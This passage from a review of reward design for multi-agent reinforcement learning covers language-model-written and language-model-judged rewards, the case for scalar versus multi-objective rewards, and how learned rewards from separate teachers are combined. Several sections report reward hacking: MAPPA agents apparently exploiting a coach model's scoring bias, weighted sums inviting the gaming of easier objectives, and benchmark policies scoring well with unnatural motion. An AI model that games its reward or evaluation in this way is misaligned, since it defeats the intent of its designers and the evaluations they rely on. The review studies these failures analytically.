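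A Eureka-style search reached an average return of 65.1 in this kitchen, compared with 65.6 for a hand-written reward. A model that could also inspect the training records and run short trials did worse, at 37.3. When the researchers gave this model measurements of which actions a candidate reward encouraged, such as starting to cook an incomplete soup, the average return rose to 87.2. They had designed those measurements by hand for this task. The ranking is uncertain because each search ran only once and the Eureka-style reward nearly caught up with twice as much training (163.1 compared with 168.0).

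In a second kitchen, where each chef can work alone, all the model-written rewards scored 345 or more, compared with 195 for the hand-written reward. In these two kitchens, at least, the model-written rewards did better where the chefs depended on each other less.

The strongest results so far come from *GARDEN* (Urgun, 2026), which sought one reward program that would work across a family of related scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol read the simulator's code, wrote its own analyses of the recordings and tested drafts in trial training runs. It produced six candidates for each family, and a fixed rule chose the one with the best task scores in three practice scenarios. Urgun then trained new teams on that reward, unchanged, in two scenarios the model had not seen.

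In Overcooked, the task return was 58.2 and 52.5 per cent higher than with the default reward. (The default may have been at a disadvantage, because the usual set-up phases out its intermediate rewards during training and Urgun kept them constant.) The other family consisted of simulated StarCraft battles, with these win rates:

| Reward | Ten marines against eleven | Ten mixed units on each side |
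|---|---|---|
| **Default** | 27.3% | 74.6% |
| **Eureka-style search** | 87.6% | 70.8% |
| **Model with standard training reports** | 91.2% | 77.1% |
| **GARDEN** | 96.1% | 83.6% |

GARDEN gained 68.8 percentage points with the identical marines and 9.0 with the mixed team. The mixed team had less room to improve, but it did worse with the Eureka-style reward than with the default one. The evidence that models can write good rewards is therefore weaker for unlike agents than for identical ones.

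These results lend some support to Su and colleagues' claim that an objective can carry over to new settings. However, Urgun reused the code, whereas Su and colleagues expect to reuse the sentence stating the objective and have a model write new code for each domain. Urgun's model also did not have to define success, because the win rate and the number of meals delivered were the measures of it.

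Wu, Zheng and Xiong (2026), in *LLM-ALSO*, tested using a language model to adapt the reward during training. Their agents look for food that they may have to collect together. People chose the possible reward terms, such as approaching food or spreading out over several targets, and the language model can change only the weights, the overall strength and the general emphasis. At set points, training splits into branches, some with a proposed change and one without. The method keeps a change only if it improves on the unchanged branch's original task score, which is calculated the same way throughout training. Wu and colleagues report better results than with a fixed reward in teams of two or three agents.

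### Judging instead of writing

A language model can also replace the task score. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports a search for a racing agent's reward. One model describes pairs of video clips, and another picks the better driver in each pair. A Bradley-Terry ranking based on these choices then selects the reward, and a person comments on the winner.

*Speaking the Language of Teamwork* uses a language model to judge, from each agent's viewpoint, whether that agent's latest action helped the team, then fits a reward function to these judgments. The prompt has the model assume that teammates will act as well as possible, so that an agent does not learn to make up for a lazy partner. Identical agents with the same task can share one reward function, but agents that differ each need their own. If the model gives conflicting answers to the same question, the learned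 reward moves towards zero. This limits the harm from the model's uncertainty but not from mistakes it makes consistently.

In *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (Li, Ren and Yan, 2026), a stronger language model called the coach scores every action of every agent from 0 to 10. The method, MAPPA, trains the team on these scores instead of a fitted reward. For each action, the coach is given the agent's role, its input, its output and the result of running its code.

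One of their teams does data science. A Data Engineer prepares the data, a Modeler trains a model on it, and an Analyst uses the model to make predictions. Suppose the Analyst fails because the prepared test data are missing. A team reward would give all three agents the same low score, whereas the coach should blame the Data Engineer for not saving the file. Difference rewards could also identify the Data Engineer as the cause, but that would require rerunning the job with a better Data Engineer, while the coach only has to read the record.

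The researchers largely determined this verdict in advance, because their prompt specifies which agent is at fault for each missing file. The prompt's scoring guide also works against the aim of sparing blameless agents. It gives a score of 2 or 3 to code that crashed because of an earlier agent's failure, but 4 or 5 to an agent whose own code had errors.

Their other team solves competition mathematics problems. One agent drafts a solution, another checks it by running code, and a third gives the final answer. The table shows accuracy on problems the teams had not seen in training. AIME is the harder of the two competitions.

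| Team's underlying model | AMC, before → after | AIME, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| **1.5 billion parameters** | 60.9% → 78.1% | 24.2% → 29.2% |
| **4 billion parameters** | 78.1% → 85.9% | 49.2% → 66.7% |

The data-science team succeeded in 12 of 24 attempts at six new tasks before training and in 16 at its best checkpoint. All these results come from single training runs, and Li and colleagues report the best checkpoint for each test. They compare the trained teams with untrained ones, so the gains show that training on the coach's scores works, but not that it works better than training on the final result alone.

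With further training, the data-science team fell back to 14 successes. It kept its gains on regression tasks, where the answer is a number, but lost them on classification tasks, where the answer is a category. The coach had been scoring all three agents 0.5 to 1.8 points higher on regression tasks. Li and colleagues suspect the agents learned to exploit this bias.

Some of that gap may have been deserved, because the team already succeeded more often at regression before training (5 of 8 attempts, compared with 7 of 16). The prompt may also have contributed. It allows the Analyst a score of 9 if the regression error is below 10 per cent of the range of values, or if a standard measure of classification quality reaches 0.85. These two thresholds need not be equally demanding. The untrained team's average regression error was already 9.8 per cent when it succeeded, and the Analyst had the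 largest initial gap in scores. The coach's apparent bias could therefore come partly from the thresholds that people wrote into its instructions.

Differences between roles create a similar problem. Training adjusts all the scores by a single average across the three agents. About halfway through training, the Analyst averaged 7.2 and the Modeler 5.3, so an ordinary action could count as good if the Analyst took it and bad if the Modeler did. Feng and colleagues found that a team-wide average could seriously harm their question-answering team.

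### "The agents should cooperate"

Su and colleagues use this instruction as an example of ambiguity. It could mean that agents should share resources, keep out of each other's way or help each other. In the phone factory, two of these readings lead to opposite behaviour.

Suppose work cannot wait between surface mounting and assembly. Assembly can handle 4 tasks in half of all steps and 8 in the other half, and surface mounting must choose its speed without knowing which capacity assembly will have. If cooperating means keeping out of the way, a model might write a reward that subtracts 1 for each task assembly has to discard. If cooperating means helping, the model might subtract 1 for each task assembly could have handled but did not receive. The table gives the average reward per step. The last column is the factory's original team reward without the energy term, assuming testing keeps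 up.

| Surface mounting sends | Keep out of the way | Help | Original reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4 tasks** | 0 | −2 | 2.0 |
| **6 tasks** | −1 | −1 | 1.5 |
| **8 tasks** | −2 | 0 | 1.0 |

Surface mounting runs slowly under the first reading and fast under the second. Both programs would match the instruction, so a manager who read only the instruction could not tell which one had trained the line.

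The slow speed scores best under the original reward because a lost task subtracts 1 and a finished phone adds only 0.5. If a finished phone added 2, the three speeds would earn 8, 9 and 10, and running fast would be best. The two readings of "cooperate" are equally good when the reward for a finished phone equals the penalty for a lost task. Choosing between the readings therefore means choosing weights, as the designer had to do before, even though the sentence contains no numbers.

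The instruction also doesn't specify who gets the credit. Urgun and Gungor tested this in the kitchen with the dividing counter, using a learning algorithm that keeps each chef's reward separate. When the hand-written intermediate rewards were split equally, the chefs' return was 65.6. When the same rewards went only to the chef who performed the rewarded action, the return fell to 0.4. The team's total reward for each event was the same, but the chef who supplied the ingredients no longer received any reward for doing so.

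### What background knowledge can settle

A language model's general knowledge is useful for facts that hold in most kitchens or factories, such as that a soup nobody ordered is worthless or that overflowing queues waste work. During reward development for *GARDEN*, the model analysed recordings of one kitchen and found that the second pot had stayed empty in all eight episodes. It wrote a reward that accounted for unmet demand, and deliveries rose from nine to twelve per episode.

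A language model that can identify desirable outcomes cannot necessarily predict how agents will respond to a reward. When Urgun and Gungor's model first penalised invalid soups, the chefs stopped delivering soup. They began to deliver valid soups only after a revision added shared credit for placing useful ingredients. In one of Urgun's battle scenarios, agents trained with the first draft of the reward won 22 of 256 battles, and agents trained with a revised draft won 238. The model needed the training results to correct either reward.

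Other missing information is specific to the designer's situation. A model can estimate the usual price of electricity, but not the penalty this factory would pay for a late order. If the designer puts that figure in the prompt, the model can work out the weights, which saves effort. But there may be no such figure for the team of explorers and guards described earlier.

A model could ask which meaning of "cooperate" the manager intended, or write both rewards and show how the line behaves under each. That would probably help, since the manager would only have to compare two results. A Eureka-style search would keep whichever reward scored better on the fitness function, without asking the manager. If that function were the factory's original reward, the search would choose the slow line, and the meaning of "cooperate" would depend on weights that somebody had already written.

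## Keeping objectives separate, and the problem of combining them

Repaired, learned and model-written rewards all produce one number per step, which fixes how much of one outcome makes up for losing another. Some researchers think this is a mistake. They would give the agents a separate number for each objective and leave the trade-off for later or to someone else.

### Can one number express any goal?

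Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reward is enough* that intelligence "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward", where the reward is a scalar (a single number). They don't see conflicting objectives as a problem, because a scalar can represent a weighted combination of objectives, and they treat multi-objective learning as a solution for special cases.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that a scalar reward is the special case of a list of rewards with one entry. They object that a weighted sum cannot reach every reasonable compromise between objectives. They add that no scalar can represent lexicographic goals, in which any gain in the first objective outweighs every gain in the second.

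Their practical objections may matter more to a designer. The engineers who build a system are often not the people who should decide its trade-offs, and priorities change after the system is in use. An agent that has learned about each objective separately can adapt to new priorities almost at once, whereas an agent that has only seen the total lacks the information to do so. Separate estimates can also reveal that a trade-off is new. In one of their examples, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The system could detect this and shut down safely or call somebody.

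*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines what the usual kind of reward, which depends only on the current step, can express. In one version of the question, a task is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward expresses the task if all of those policies are optimal and every other policy is worse. The paper proves that some tasks have no such reward, such as requiring a robot on a grid to always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

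A smaller example shows why. An agent passes through two states, has two actions, and should choose a different action in each state. If both orders are optimal, then each action is optimal in each state, so choosing the same action twice is also optimal. To rule that out, the reward would need to depend on the earlier choice.

Such cases were common among random tasks. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, and in nearly all of the environments some sets had no suitable reward. Random sets of policies may not resemble the tasks people want done, however. They also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, and they show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments even when no single reward works in both. This result applies to teams because, if one member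 is replaced, there may be no single reward that suits both the old team and the new one.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a scalar can express. They start from a designer's preferences between histories, which are complete records of what happened, and between gambles over histories. Four of their conditions come from the economists' standard theory of choice under risk:

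- The designer can compare any two gambles, if only to call them equally good (completeness).
- The preferences contain no cycles (transitivity).
- If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B (continuity).
- A preference for A over B survives if both are mixed with the same chance of a third outcome (independence).

Preferences that meet these conditions have a utility function u whose average ranks every gamble correctly. The reward for a step can then be the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far, though this reward may depend on everything that has happened. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition to get a reward that depends only on the current step. Roughly, putting the same step in front of two histories must shrink the difference in their utility by a fixed factor, which acts as the discount for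 that step. The task of choosing a different action in each state breaks this condition.

Goals with several objectives often violate one of the first four axioms. Suppose a factory manager wants as many phones as possible, provided the line loses no more than one task a day on average. Each day, plan A makes 6 phones and loses no tasks, while plan B makes 10 and loses two. The manager prefers A because B exceeds the limit. Now suppose the factory closes on a random half of all days. Plan A then averages 3 phones and no lost tasks a day, and plan B averages 5 phones and one lost task. Plan B is now within the limit, so the manager prefers it. Adding the same chance of closure to both plans reversed the preference, which violates independence.

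A defender of scalar reward could say the limit was a crude substitute for a penalty for lost tasks. That seems right for lost tasks but less so for a legal limit on average emissions, which the factory must meet as written. Lexicographic goals violate continuity, and few people hold them literally. A manager who put safety strictly first would give up all production to reduce the chance of an injury by one in a billion. Most people who say "safety first" probably mean that safety has a very large weight, and a scalar reward can express that.

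The result does not help a designer who cannot say how much newly mapped ground is worth an hour of guarding. That designer's preferences are incomplete, so there is no utility function for the reward to represent.

### What a weighted sum misses

Xia and Herrmann give the team a vector reward, with one number per objective, and each joint policy has one expected return per objective. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A policy that no other dominates is Pareto optimal, and the returns of all such policies form the Pareto front. To pick one policy, Xia and Herrmann use a weighted sum of the returns, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

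Suppose a team that explores and guards has three plans. Exploring all the time earns 10 for mapping and 0 for guarding, or (10, 0). Guarding all the time earns (0, 10), and dividing the time earns (4, 4). No plan dominates another. If mapping has weight w and guarding has weight 1 − w, the plans score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Either w or 1 − w is at least one half, so one of the extreme plans scores at least 5. No weights make (4, 4) the best plan, even though many people would choose it.

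A different rule, such as scoring each run by the lower of its two totals, does pick the compromise.

| Plan | Weighted sum, equal weights | Lower of the two totals |
|---|---|---|
| **Explore only: (10, 0)** | 5 | 0 |
| **Guard only: (0, 10)** | 5 | 0 |
| **Divide the time: (4, 4)** | 4 | 4 |
| **Toss a coin between the first two** | 5 | 0 in every run |

The coin toss averages 5 for mapping and 5 for guarding, which is better on both than the compromise's (4, 4). If only long-run averages matter, nothing is lost by using the weighted sum. But if an unguarded night is a disaster whatever happened the night before, the compromise is better and the weighted sum gives the wrong answer.

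Defenders of scalar reward can reply that the lower of two totals is still one number. They can give this reward step by step, using the rule from Bowling and colleagues. If the totals so far are 3 for mapping and 2 for guarding, another unit of guarding raises the lower total and gives a reward of 1, while another unit of mapping gives no reward. The agents need to know the running totals, but they train on an ordinary scalar.

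This reply succeeds as far as expression goes. The example refutes weighted sums of the returns, not scalar rewards.

The designer still has to choose the rule, and taking the lower of two totals assumes that one unit of mapping is worth one unit of guarding.

A designer could also apply a non-linear score to the average returns instead of to each run. The coin toss would then score 5, the lower of its two averages (5 and 5), and win. This kind of score breaks independence, since a mixture of two plans that are each worth 0 is worth 5. It also causes trouble when agents have separate goals, because games with vector payoffs need not have a Nash equilibrium, as Vamplew and colleagues point out.

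Suppose two agents each choose A or B. The first receives (1, 0) if both choose A, (0, 1) if both choose B and (0, 0) otherwise, and it scores its average payoffs x and y as x² + y². The second wants the choices to differ. Squaring gives uneven averages a higher score, so the first agent always does best by sticking to one option. The second then picks the other option, which makes the first want to switch, and they never settle. With a scalar payoff, both could reach an equilibrium by choosing at random. A team that shares one score avoids the problem.

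### Teams that learn with several objectives

Xia and Herrmann's method, MIRL, uses two levels of weights. The user supplies a fixed team weighting, which determines how the system evaluates results. Each agent also learns its own weighting, which affects only how it learns.

A central critic first applies COMA's counterfactual baseline to each objective separately to estimate how much an agent's action changed it. The agent combines these estimates using its own weights and updates its policy. The algorithm then collects new runs, scores them using the team weighting, and adjusts each agent's weights to improve the team's result.

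Suppose an action improves the task score by 2 and worsens the energy score by 1. With equal weights, the combined reward is +0.5, so an agent learns to repeat the action. For an agent with learned weights of 0.2 for the task and 0.8 for energy, the reward is −0.4, so it learns to avoid the action. One agent can therefore save energy while another does the travelling, even though the user asked for the same balance from the whole team. In the static version, each agent keeps one set of weights throughout a run. In the dynamic version, the weights change with what the agent observes.

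The tests added energy use as a second objective to four simple movement tasks. The table gives each method's hypervolume, where higher is better. For two objectives, this is the area of outcomes, measured from a poor reference point, that at least one of the method's policies matches or beats. MO-COMA is the same method without the individual weights, and PPO is a standard learning algorithm.

| Task | Best PPO version | MO-COMA | MIRL, static | MIRL, dynamic |
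|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spread** | 1,512 | 1,570 | 1,581 | 1,595 |
| **Formation** | 1,975 | 2,179 | 2,187 | 2,196 |
| **Line** | 1,697 | 1,959 | 1,957 | 1,966 |
| **Reference** | 2,413 | 2,567 | 2,587 | 2,587 |

MO-COMA beat the best PPO version by 4 to 15 per cent. Learning individual weights added at most another 1.6 per cent, and on Line the gain of 7 was much smaller than the standard deviation between training runs, which was about 25. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from keeping the objectives separate while assigning credit. The agents share one policy network, with a label to identify each agent, so these tests provide little evidence about teams whose members have different abilities.

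MIRL still relies on a team weighting, but it trains a separate policy for each of several weightings and keeps the policies that no other dominates. Somebody has to choose one of these policies, but they can look at the results first, which is easier than guessing a weight and waiting to see what it does.

*Achieving Equilibrium Under Utility Heterogeneity* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder case, in which every agent has its own rewards and private weights. The aim is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, where no agent expects to gain by changing its policy, given what it believes about the others' private weights.

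They state that this kind of equilibrium is "inapplicable" if agents know only that the others' weights are uniformly random. This is surprising, because the theory normally starts from a known distribution of private preferences, and such equilibria exist under fairly ordinary conditions. Their other two theorems are less surprising. An equilibrium exists if agents can see each other's weights, or if each agent's weights depend continuously on its own observation.

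They built a method for each of these two situations. In the first, every agent receives all the agents' weights while acting. In the second, a central critic uses all the agents' observations, actions and weights during training, and an attention mechanism estimates how much each agent affects the others. After training, each agent acts on its own observation. The table shows the average utility per agent in four of the nine test environments.

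| Environment | Own weights only | Everybody's weights | Attention during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Catch** | 161.0 | 255.9 | 528.1 |
| **Escort** | 290.0 | 569.9 | 613.8 |
| **Walker** | −102.4 | −31.4 | −25.8 |
| **Spread** | −130.7 | −128.3 | −53.8 |

The attention method had the highest average utility in all nine environments and the largest hypervolume in six. This is good evidence that agents with different priorities learn better when training takes those priorities into account. In the experiments, however, each agent's weights were a fixed linear function of its observation, so the critic had a stable pattern to learn.

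The researchers ranked the methods by averaging the agents' utilities, so a study designed around private utilities still needed a common scale. Each agent's weights add up to 1, but this doesn't ensure equal treatment, because the weights multiply rewards that have their own units. If one agent's rewards were recorded in metres and another's in centimetres, the second would count a hundred times as much.

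### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing scale

The same difficulty arises when MAGPIE, Mu and colleagues' method, adds up reward models learned from separate teachers. Economists have long asked whether a designer can combine separate judgements without choosing weights. John Harsanyi gave the best-known partial answer in 1955.

Harsanyi assumed that each member of a group has preferences over gambles that meet the four standard conditions, and that the group's own preferences meet them too. He also assumed that the group agrees with its members whenever they all agree. It then follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities,

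U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

with no negative weights.

If the teachers are the members and the team is the group, this is a good argument for adding. It also bears on the compromise of (4, 4). Suppose one teacher values only the amount of mapping and the other only the amount of guarding. Both prefer the coin toss, which gives each of them 5 on average instead of 4, so a designer who insists on (4, 4) overrules both teachers.

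That may only mean the teachers' utilities are wrong. If the first hours of guarding and of mapping matter most, each teacher's utility might be the square root of that teacher's total. The compromise is then worth 2 + 2 = 4, and each extreme plan is worth √10, or about 3.2. A sum with equal weights now picks the compromise, so a weighted sum of utilities can succeed where a weighted sum of raw returns fails.

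The theorem does not determine the weights. A utility function represents the same preferences after multiplication by any positive number, so tripling u₂ and dividing a₂ by three leaves the weighted sum unchanged. "Equal weights" has no meaning until somebody fixes the scale of each utility, and a member's preferences between gambles do not determine that scale.

### What MAGPIE adds together

Mu and colleagues prove in Theorem 3 that, with enough comparisons, each learned reward approaches αrᵢ + β, where rᵢ is the reward behind the teacher's preferences, α is a positive scale factor and β is a constant. The theorem covers one agent at a time, so each agent could have a different α. Theorem 4, as printed, uses the same α and β for all agents.

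When every run has the same length, as on the phone line, the constants are harmless because they add the same amount to every total, but the scale factors can still cause harm. Suppose two agents' true returns are (4, 1) under policy X and (2, 2) under policy Y, and the second agent's learned reward is three times its true scale.

| Policy | True returns | True sum | Learned returns | Learned sum |
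|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 4 and 1 | 5 | 4 and 3 | 7 |
| **Y** | 2 and 2 | 4 | 2 and 6 | 8 |

X is better on the true sum, but Y is better on the learned one. Both reward models agree perfectly with their teachers, so checking their accuracy would not reveal the error.

The same change of scale can break Assumption 7, which requires that when a teacher prefers a change, its agent gains more from it than the other agents lose in total. Suppose the first agent can move the team from Y to X. On the true scale, it gains 2 and the second agent loses 1, so the assumption holds. On the learned scale, the second agent loses 3, so the assumption fails.

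MAGPIE's regulariser penalises disagreement between a teacher and the summed reward, but cannot determine which scale is right. One teacher prefers X and the other prefers Y, so the sum must disagree with one of them. The learned sums differ by 1, as do the true sums, and the penalty is 0.02 in both cases.

Giving each agent its own αᵢ could repair the theorem, but the guarantee would then apply to α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + …, a team objective whose weights nobody chose.

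### Why a consistent teacher counts for more

The Bradley-Terry formula does fix a scale for each reward model, but it takes that scale from how consistently the teacher chooses. A more general version of the formula makes this visible:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(R(A) − R(B))))

Here k measures the teacher's consistency. The comparisons determine only the product of k and the difference in returns, so a model that leaves out k, as MAGPIE's does, absorbs it into the reward.

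Suppose two teachers each compare runs whose true returns differ by 1. The first picks the better run 73 per cent of the time (k = 1), and the second 95 per cent of the time (k = 3). The second agent's reward will then be three times too large, as in the table above, though its teacher might just be more attentive or its role easier to judge. For example, a dropped part is easier to see than a slightly late handoff, but that does not make it three times as important.

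The teachers in MAGPIE's experiments were perfectly consistent, so their choices set no upper limit on the scale of the learned rewards. Each reward's scale depends instead on factors such as training length and any bound on the rewards. Those settings were the same for every agent, which may have kept the scales similar.

The tasks may also have hidden the problem. In Speaker-Listener, a correct message does not hurt the listener. If one joint policy is best for every role, it is best under any positive weights, so the scale matters only where roles conflict, as when surface mounting sends assembly more work than it can handle. Such conflicts can occur on the phone line, but MAGPIE came close to the true reward's performance there, so the error was probably small. The defending boats described earlier are a clearer warning, because even an accurate reward model did harm once its weight was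 too high.

### Rules that need no weights

If one policy is better than another for every role, it Pareto-dominates the other, and the designer can choose it without putting the roles' results on a common scale. But dominance settles few choices. If results for different roles varied independently, one of two policies would dominate the other a quarter of the time with three roles, and about 0.2 per cent of the time with ten. Roles in a cooperative team often succeed together, which would raise these figures, but the difficult choices are between policies that favour different roles.

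The teachers could also vote. Suppose surface mounting's teacher ranks three policies in the order P, Q, R, assembly's ranks them Q, R, P, and testing's ranks them R, P, Q. A majority prefers P to Q, Q to R, and R to P. These preferences form a cycle, so no scalar reward can represent them. Voting also ignores how much is at stake, because two teachers with slight preferences outvote one who foresees a disaster.

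### Finding a common scale

The easiest remedy is normalising: the designer could rescale every learned return so that the worst recorded run scores 0 and the best scores 1. This removes the effect of the teachers' consistency, but it gives every role the same total importance, which is itself a choice of weights. It also depends on what the recordings contain. Suppose two agents' returns normally lie between 4 and 6, but the first agent's recordings include one breakdown that scored −94. The first agent's range is then 100 instead of 2, so an ordinary difference of 2 counts for 0.02, while the same difference counts for 1 for the other agent.

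Even two measures with the same range need a weight. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains language models to search for information, and scores both the answer and the progress in finding evidence from 0 to 1. The combined reward is the answer score plus 0.25 times the progress score, so a perfect answer always gets a higher reward than a completely wrong one.

When answer scores are close, progress can still reverse their order. With a weight of 0.25 on progress, an answer score of 0.6 with progress of 0.2 gives 0.65, and an answer score of 0.5 with progress of 0.8 gives 0.70, so the worse answer ranks higher. With a weight of 0.1, the better answer would rank higher, by 0.62 to 0.58. The researchers still had to choose a weight, and they did so sensibly, by trying several on 3,840 saved attempts and counting such reversals before settling on 0.25.

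A more promising remedy is to add a few comparisons of the whole team. The separate teachers would still supply the detail of each role, so a judge of the joint result would only need to supply the ratios between the roles' weights. With two agents, whose learned returns have weights a and b, the only unknown is the ratio a/b. Suppose the judge prefers policy X, with learned returns of 4 and 3, to policy Y, with returns of 2 and 6. Then 4a + 3b > 2a + 6b, so a must be more than 1.5 times b. If the judge also prefers Y to a policy Z with returns of 3 and 0, then 2a + 6b > 3a, so a must be less than 6 times b. The correct ratio is 3, and further comparisons would narrow the range.

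With n agents there are n − 1 ratios to find, far fewer unknowns than in a whole reward function. The comparisons must involve a conflict between roles, since preferring a run that is better for every agent gives no information about the ratios. Mu and colleagues would object that people find these judgements hardest, which is a fair concern, but the judge would need to make far fewer of them. Kou and colleagues' method already collects a team label alongside the individual ones, so gathering both kinds is practical, at least with a scripted teacher.

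The judge in this scheme never writes down a weight, but each choice between X and Y is still a decision about how much one role's loss matters. Someone has to make this trade-off whenever separate judgements are combined, unless the team's teachers all judge by the same overall result. In that case, their rewards would rank policies identically and the scale would not matter, but there would also be little left to combine.

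A fairly simple experiment could test how much the problem matters in practice. Researchers could take a task with real conflicts between roles and a known team reward, such as the phone line with small buffers, and make one teacher three or ten times as consistent as the others. If the line's true return stayed the same, the missing scale would be mainly a flaw in the theorem. If it fell, they could add 10, 50 or 200 team-level comparisons to see how many are needed to recover the loss. Using people as the teachers would also show how much their consistency differs between roles, which researchers cannot learn from simulated teachers.

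## Does learning the reward remove the design work?

Researchers who learn rewards from human judgments expect people to find judging behaviour easier than writing a formula for it. There is fairly good evidence that people write rewards badly, but much weaker evidence that judging saves them work, especially for teams of agents.

### How people get on with written rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning an hour to set up an agent for a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. For 53 per cent of them, the best policy under the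 reward they submitted failed the task in at least some layouts of the grid.

One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. Together these rewards make drinking forever the best policy, although each looks sensible on its own. An agent that stays at the water earns 0.3 at every step, while one that walks to the food may become thirsty on the way and start receiving −1 per step. Most participants (83 per cent) ranked the four situations by how good each one was, although training maximises the sum of rewards over time.

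Tuning a reward by trial and error also fits it to the training set-up. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards for this task with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and the two resulting rankings had a correlation of only 0.07. A designer who changes the learning settings may therefore have to tune the reward again.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, counted how much tuning people do. Eleven practitioners adjusted the eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft, trying to match an expert's preferences between pairs of recorded landings. Five of them saw the total reward their weights gave to each recording. The other six also saw a score for how well the weights agreed with the expert. (If 12 of 15 pairs agree and 3 disagree, the score is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6.)

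Participants without the score changed the weights 50 times on average, and agents trained on their final rewards hit the landing pad in 20 per cent of attempts. Those who had the score made 44 changes on average, and their agents succeeded in 63 per cent. The groups were small and the results varied a lot, but the gain suggests that comparisons can help people write a reward as well as serve as a substitute for writing one. The expert had labelled 148 pairs, but a label and a weight change take different amounts of time, so these counts don't show which method is quicker.

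Published rewards have similar problems. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied eight simple checks to rewards from earlier research on self-driving cars and found near-universal flaws.

These results support the case for learning rewards, but they all come from single-agent tasks. Other studies of the design process also used single-agent tasks. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) asked participants how quick and easy they found it to design a reward, and *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) looked at how long practitioners spent choosing between ready-made rewards. Nobody seems to have measured how long it takes to write a reward for a mixed team.

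### What people still supplied

The table lists what people contributed to the main learning methods described so far.

| Method | Source of the judgements | What people still chose |
|---|---|---|
| **MAGPIE** | A hand-written scoring rule for each role | The rules, the length and number of recordings, and adding the rewards together |
| **Zhang and colleagues' offline method** | The true reward, with random errors | Which kinds of team to record, and the weights on smoothing and pessimism |
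| **O-MAPL** | The known quality of each set of recordings | Which sets to compare, and the form of the sum that combines the agents |
| **AMADPO** | A script that knew which policy controlled each agent | Which policies to mix, and how agents' scores become weights |
| **Defending boats** | A script written by ChatGPT | The three requirements, the original reward and the weight on the learned one |
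| **Eureka** | A fitness function | The fitness function, the task description and the size of the search |
| **GARDEN** | The task's own score | The practice scenarios and the rule for choosing a winner |
| **MAPPA** | A language model that scores each action | The prompt, including a scoring guide and rules about which agent is at fault |

The first five methods learn from comparisons or ratings, all generated by programs that already contained a standard of good behaviour. This is a reasonable way to test a learning algorithm, because researchers can produce thousands of labels and check the result, but it cannot show that writing the reward was the bottleneck. If a researcher hides a benchmark's reward, generates comparisons from it and trains a team that does equally well, the experiment shows that the method can recover a reward somebody had already written.

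Research on demonstrations has the same limitation. In *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026), people demonstrated six missions to a swarm of robots, but the researchers also wrote a reward formula for each mission. The reward for standing still, for example, is minus the swarm's average speed. The printed formula for holding a target speed lacks a minus sign, so it would reward the swarm for missing the target. This is presumably a misprint, but it shows how easily someone can make a mistake in even a one-line reward.

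The rule for combining rewards can cause trouble even if every reward is sound. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a fixed weighted sum can lead to reward hacking, because different combinations of results can have the same total. With equal weights, an agent that scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for clarity earns as much as one with the scores reversed. Training can then settle on whichever result is easier to achieve.

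Having a language model write the reward replaces some of the old design choices with new ones. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* puts 14 methods that do this into a common framework with more than 300 configurable choices, such as how many candidate rewards to try and what feedback the model gets. Of the 30 choices tested on simulated tasks, only four clearly helped.

However, people can reuse a search procedure across tasks, whereas they usually have to tune reward weights for each one. The researchers improved one procedure by trying 24 variants on four tasks, then made a second version by changing only the score that ranks the candidates. The two versions took the top two places in a comparison across 21 tasks, and still did when the tasks used in development were excluded. This is probably the best evidence that moving design work from the reward to the search procedure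 can also reduce it, because the procedure worked on tasks it wasn't developed on. The evidence would be stronger if the tasks had included mixed teams and the ranking had not relied on the benchmarks' own scores.

Those scores sometimes failed to reflect what people wanted. On two tasks where a simulated humanoid was meant to walk or crawl, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward, and the human raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote simple policies that hopped backwards or rocked on the spot, and these earned about as much. In another task, a robot that was meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

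### When people do the judging

Real people can teach a single agent with a moderate number of comparisons. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), six people each answered 100 questions about an agent that had to find a goal in a maze. The agent scored 122.6 with the learned reward, compared with 134.6 with the true reward. Pooling the six people's answers gave better results than most of their answers did alone.

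However, people are less consistent than scripts. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used feedback from 50 people who watched an agent learn and continuously rated it between −1 and 1. The same person often rated similar behaviour very differently at different times. Ji and Chen suggest that people reward exploration early on but later expect the agent to make progress on the task.

Their method therefore compares only behaviour from the same five seconds. Ten consecutive ratings give 45 pairs, and the method treats two ratings as equal if they differ by less than 5 per cent of the scale. It trains one reward model per person and combines the models' outputs by vote to decide which behaviour was better. On the harder tasks, agents trained on the voted reward beat agents trained on a detailed reward written by experts.

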